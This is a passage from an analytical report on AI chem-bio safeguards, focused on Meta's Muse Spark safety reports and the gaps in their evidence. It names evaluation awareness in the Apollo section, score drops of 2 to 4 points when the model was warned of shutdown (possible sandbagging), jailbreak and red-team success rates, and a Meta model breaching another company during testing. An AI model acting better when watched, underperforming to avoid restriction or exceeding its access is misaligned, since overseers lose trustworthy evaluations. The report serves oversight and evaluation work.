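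The best reply is that gates delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. If open models stay six months behind and closed models have effective safeguards, attackers are limited to roughly what frontier models could do six months earlier. Suppose the annual risk from the best model available to attackers doubles every year. A six-month delay would then make the risk at any given moment about 29% lower than without gates (1 − 2^(−0.5)). Those figures are invented, and the benefit shrinks as open models catch up. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models on hacking through most of 2025.

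Governments and companies can also use the delay to build other defences, without which it only postpones the danger. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures from the research organisation RAND, including limiting access to the most dangerous biological data, making materials harder to obtain, detecting misuse early and preparing public health services so well that an attack looks less worthwhile. These measures, and chemical equivalents such as controls on precursors, would work whichever model an attacker used.

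Supporters argue that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Delangue's argument is stronger for hacking than for weapons, because a company can install a software fix in hours, while a hospital has no such fix to protect its patients from a chemical agent.

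If open models weaken the gates on closed ones, that is a reason to assess open releases at least as carefully. US policy has so far done the opposite. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews leave out open models. The June executive order also defines covered models by their hacking ability, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, so a model dangerous only in chemistry might not qualify.

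Developers of open models can still hold back the weights while they test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai was concerned about hacking, but a developer worried about chemical or biological weapons could use such a delay to run a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's.

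## The whole procedure in one release, Meta's Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, but its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. In its framework, Meta promises such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so the 20-day gap breaks no stated rule. The launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), already refers readers to the report, so Meta may have published an earlier version or edited the post later. At least one important result was public on launch day, when Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported the 98% refusal rate on a biological test.

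Before the launch, Meta made a preliminary assessment and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards, then let a small percentage of its users try early versions.

### The standard

Meta assessed whether Muse Spark could substantially help people obtain known chemical or biological weapons. It thought the model might pose similar risks with new kinds of biological weapons, but put off a full assessment of those until a later deployment called for one.

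The assessment covered Meta's own chat product "without an API" (an interface that lets developers connect their own software to the model). But Meta offered selected users a private preview of an API in its launch post, so the published findings do not fully cover that preview.

On launch day, Meta published the version of its framework that sets the pass marks for BioTIER, the biological refusal test. It already had the 98% result by then. Meta may have settled the marks internally before testing, but outsiders cannot confirm that from the publication dates.

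### What the model could do without safeguards

Muse Spark scored 85.6% on the chemistry questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts had scored about 60% on a subset of the WMDP questions. Meta concluded that leading models had largely saturated the test, so it needed tasks closer to what an attacker would have to do.

Meta worked with outside specialists and the British AI company Faculty to write tasks about steps that would otherwise stop an attacker. The table shows how many of these tasks each model answered well enough to count as at least "possibly enabling".

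| Tasks | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical: synthesis | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Chemical: purification | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Chemical: manufacture | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Chemical: formulation | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **All chemical tasks** | **10 of 15** | **8 of 15** |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational, such as planning | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

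Muse Spark's lead in chemistry comes from one synthesis task and the only manufacture task, which are too few tasks to rank the two models. Several synthesis tasks also shared a format and differed mainly in the chemical agent, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated tasks would. The test still separates strong models from weak ones, since two other open-weight models did not reach the mark on any chemical task.

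The report gives Muse Spark's biological result as 53% in the text and 50% in the chart. No whole number of tasks out of 16 comes to 53%, so the chart's 50% (8 of 16) is probably right.

### What the 50% and 70% marks mean

For each task, Meta sampled up to ten answers that were not refusals. An automated judge graded them against an expert-written rubric. Meta called the result "possibly enabling" if the answers earned at least 50% of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%. The judge was the best open-weight model in the comparison, so it also graded its own answers.

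These marking schemes, like others of their kind, give marks for detail whether or not the answer would work. They also listed "critical failures", but Meta left these out of the published scores because experts disagreed about how to define them.

An answer that earns 12 of 20 points scores 60% and counts as possibly enabling, even if it contains a mistake that would ruin the work. An answer that supplies the one step an attacker was missing does not count if it earns only 9 points, or 45%.

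The experts also disagreed about the design of some tasks and about what score would matter in the real world. The two marks are therefore conventions, and a result of 10 out of 15 could change considerably if Meta moved them. To check the scores, Meta asked a separate group of specialists to review some of the tasks and Muse Spark's answers. Their feedback supported the view that the model could lower barriers for attackers, which helps support Meta's rating because it does not depend on where the marks lie.

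Muse Spark had no tools in these tests, which Meta ran on isolated computers to protect the sensitive material. Meta described the scores as a lower bound and expected the model to do significantly better with internet access or uploaded documents. Meta's framework calls for testing a model with the tools that the planned release will include, so the most important chemical test did not meet that standard.

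The missing tools did not affect the rating, because Meta rated the unsafeguarded model "high risk" anyway. They matter more for the next step, because if tools make each dangerous answer more useful, the safeguards must fail less often. Meta did not measure how much more useful tools would make the answers.

### How often the product refused

Meta says it protects Muse Spark with filtered training data, safety training, guardrails in the product and automated monitoring of live traffic. The safety report also describes measures to deter persistent misuse and to spot suspicious behaviour over long periods. Meta withholds most details because publishing them could weaken the safeguards. Its published evidence on chemical and biological misuse consists of refusal rates, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the monitoring would catch someone or whether a banned user could return.

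Meta measured refusals on Meta AI, the complete product. It then repeated two of the tests with five fixed attacks.

| Test | Refused without an attack | Refused under the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own chemical test | 99.4% | 99.4% to 100% |
| BioTIER | 98.0% | 92.6% to 99.2% |
| Questions on dangerous human pathogens | 94.3% | No result given |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 86.7% | No result given |

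The BioTIER results are far above the pass marks of 80% for plain requests and 40% under attack. The second mark is ambiguous, but Muse Spark passes even on the stricter reading, in which the safeguards must hold against every attack on the same 40% of requests. The failure rates under the five attacks add up to 18.1%, so the safeguards must have held against all five on at least 81.9% of requests.

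The chemical results would easily meet the biological pass marks if those also applied to chemistry. None of the five attacks lowered the chemical refusal rate below its level without an attack. This result doesn't show whether the safeguards are very strong or the attacks are too familiar to challenge them.

The safeguards seem weaker on virology questions. SecureBio, which helped develop the virology test, had labelled 63 of its text questions as ones a model should refuse, and Meta AI answered about eight of them. Such questions may be harder to recognise because they resemble ordinary laboratory problems. The chemical test may contain fewer such questions, which would make 99.4% easier to achieve.

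Meta wrote and graded the chemical test, which covers development, procurement, production, devices, security and ways around regulation. Outside consultants thought the coverage of Meta's refusal tests was broadly appropriate. But Meta used a preliminary version of the chemical test, and no outside organisation published a chemical result to compare with Meta's. BioTIER is stronger evidence in this respect because SecureBio supplies it to other testers on request.

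Meta's comparisons with rivals favour its own product. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 97.6% of the chemical requests and GPT-5.4 refused 88.4%, but Meta tested both through developer interfaces, which leave out any extra safeguards in the rivals' own apps. It tested Meta AI with all of the product's safeguards in place.

Meta published false-refusal rates for general, cyber and agent requests, but not for chemistry. Muse Spark on its own refused 11.0% of harmless cyber questions, while Meta AI in its default mode refused 30.3%. If the chemical safeguards are equally broad, the safeguards behind the 99.4% figure may also block harmless questions from students and working chemists.

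### What happened when attackers adapted

Meta tested stronger attacks on a general set of 202 harmful requests covering ten subjects. Testers started with plain requests, then used fixed attacks, then longer, more carefully written ones. In the last stage, an AI attacker held conversations of up to five turns and learned from its failures. Testers counted a request as broken and stopped working on it once any attack succeeded.

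Together, all the attack stages broke 44.6% of the requests to Muse Spark, or about 90 of the 202, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adaptive attacker alone was not responsible for the whole 44.6%.

That result was for the model alone. Meta AI's slower "Thinking" mode did worse, at 52.0%, despite its additional safeguards. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's standing instructions, which made the model more willing to comply. The figure was 63% before Meta revised those instructions. A layer that a developer adds to make a product more useful can therefore weaken its safeguards.

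Scale AI also found the product riskier than the model alone, with average risk scores on its own test of 24.0 for the product and 20.3 for the model. Meta presents this as independent testing, but Kahn reports that Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. Wang's position gives him authority over Meta's releases. The connection probably did not distort the result much, since the result was unfavourable to Meta, but it does affect whether Scale AI counts as an outside check.

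The 44.6% does not apply directly to chemical weapons, for several reasons:

- The requests covered other kinds of harm, and safeguards can be much stronger in one subject than another. Muse Spark came third of four models on the general test, but it was the hardest to break on cyber requests.
- The testers had automated access, which ordinary users of the chat product did not have.
- The test left out continuous monitoring and any intervention it might trigger.
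- One harmful answer was enough to count as a success, while someone making a weapon might need many.

The figure still matters because Meta published no test of its chemical safeguards against adaptive attacks. It only planned to investigate these attacks in future, although it assumes in its framework that attackers on a closed product will use state-of-the-art methods. Suppose, for illustration, that adaptive attacks succeeded on 5% of chemical requests, about a tenth of the general rate for the product. The safeguards would then fail more than eight times as often as they did on plain requests, where the failure rate was 0.6%.

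Human testers did not fill this gap. Meta gave a team from HandshakeAI access before release. The team spent about 149 hours on attacks, prioritising sexual, violent and non-violent crimes, and self-harm. Nine of its 58 attempts on Meta AI succeeded. After Meta made improvements, the team retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and two succeeded. This is good evidence that Meta responded to the team's findings, but it provides little information about chemical weapons.

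### When the model recognised a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found more evaluation awareness (recognition of being tested) in Muse Spark than in any other model it had examined. Muse Spark often identified Apollo's scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, good test results may overstate how well it will behave after release.

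Meta replied that this was "not a blocking concern for release". It compared the model's behaviour with and without signs of awareness and found a significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Meta also pointed out that Apollo's results did not show that awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

For the chemical and biological tests, Meta used another model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs of awareness that it was being tested. Meta reported no such signs in the refusal tests. Among the capability tests it reported, they were most common on WMDP's chemistry questions, at 2.1%. The published results of this search do not cover the 15 chemical tasks behind the "high risk" rating.

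Meta acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When Meta asked Muse Spark whether a chemical or biological task was a test, it answered yes about 33% of the time. In another experiment, Meta warned the model that a strong score might lead to restrictions or shutdown. Its scores on chemical and biological questions fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while its general knowledge scores did not change.

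A drop like that could hide a dangerous ability, but it would not have changed Meta's rating of the model, which was already "high risk". The refusal tests are more of a concern because the release depended on them. If the model refused more often when it suspected a test, 99.4% would overstate how well its refusals protect the public. The lack of any sign of suspicion is reassuring, but the model could have suspected a test without showing it. Meta could check further by comparing the test results with how often the model refuses harmful requests in real conversations.

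### Whether the evidence supports the rating

Meta's precautionary rating of the unsafeguarded model is well supported. The tasks covered chemical weapons directly, specialists reviewed some of the answers, and the missing tools probably made the model look less capable than it was.

The evidence for "moderate or lower" is weaker. It shows that people who ask plainly or copy a well-known attack will rarely get an answer, but not how long a determined novice would need to get past the safeguards or how much useful help they would then get. Meta says it usually assesses residual risk by working through threat scenarios with the safeguards in place, but for Muse Spark it published only the conclusion.

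Leaving out fine-tuning was reasonable, since users had no access to the model's parameters. The undisclosed monitoring may also stop attackers whom the refusals miss, but that possibility is not evidence that it does. Muse Spark passed Meta's published test by a wide margin, but the test was much easier to withstand than the attacks Meta expects in its framework. The rating is plausible for a chat product, but the public evidence does not establish it.

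### The later Muse models

At the April launch, Meta announced a Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem at once, and said it would introduce the mode gradually. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June, eight weeks after the announcement. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July and was a larger change, because Meta opened it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools.

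| | Muse Spark, April | Contemplating, June | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main access assessed | Meta's chat product | Meta's chat product | Developer interface with tools |
| Chemical and biological risk without safeguards | High | High | High |
| Cyber risk without safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High |
| Residual risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
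| WMDP chemistry score | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Chemical requests refused | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| BioTIER requests refused | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| New results on the 15 chemical tasks | Yes | No | No |

"High" in the table includes cases where Meta could not rule out that level. The ratings for chemical and biological risk stayed the same, but in the June figures, failures on BioTIER more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.6% of requests, or from about 10 of the 501 to about 23. Meta still described the refusals as state-of-the-art and kept the same safeguards. The result was well above the 80% pass mark, so a model could lose a lot of protection and still pass.

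For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta extended its safeguards to the developer interface and added new ones. It found that the model was more capable on some scientific tests but did not create a new kind of chemical or biological risk. For the 15 chemical tasks, however, it referred readers to the April results. Meta had said then that tools would probably raise those scores, and it was now giving tools to developers. The rating was already "high", so new results could not have moved it there from "moderate or lower", but they could have shown whether the safeguards needed to be stronger.

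Version 1.1 resisted general jailbreaks much better than the original Muse Spark. The July report gives attack success rates of 25.2% for the original and 0.5% for version 1.1. The April report gave 44.6% for the original, so figures from the two reports are not comparable. Version 1.1 also refused fewer harmless requests on two tests, which suggests that the improvement did not come just from refusing more. The result weakens the concern about adaptive attacks on the newer model, though the jailbreak tests still used general requests.

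Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that a Meta model had breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. Wang said Meta had not yet needed to pause any work for safety reasons. Although the incident concerned hacking, it shows that a developer's tests can run under conditions the developer did not intend.

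In October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, which it described as its most capable model. It is unclear whether Meta has published a preparedness report for it, so its chemical and biological ratings are uncertain, as are any changes to the tests. Meta's framework calls for a report on any new frontier model trained from scratch and on major updates. Until such a report is available, Muse Spark's ratings can't be assumed to apply to Muse Wonder.

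### A checklist for reading a safeguards report

| What to look for | Muse Spark in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pass mark that the developer published before testing | No: the biological mark appeared on launch day, and chemistry had none |
| Capability tests without refusals and with the product's tools | Partly: Meta suppressed most refusals, but the chemical tasks had no tools |
| Direct evidence about chemistry | Yes, from 15 tasks and a refusal test, both commissioned or written by Meta |
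| Tests of the complete product in every form of release | Partly: Meta tested the chat product, but the assessment did not cover the private developer preview |
| Attackers who adapt, working on chemical requests | No: Meta used five fixed attacks |
| False refusals of harmless chemistry questions | No figure |
| An outside check of the chemical safeguards | Limited: consultants reviewed the tests' coverage, with no published outside attack |
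| A stated argument from test results to residual risk | No: Meta gave refusal rates and a conclusion |
| Figures that agree within the report and with later ones | No: the biological result appears as both 50% and 53%, and Meta later changed the general jailbreak figure |
| New tests when access or abilities change | Partly: Meta repeated the refusal tests, but gave no new results for the chemical tasks |
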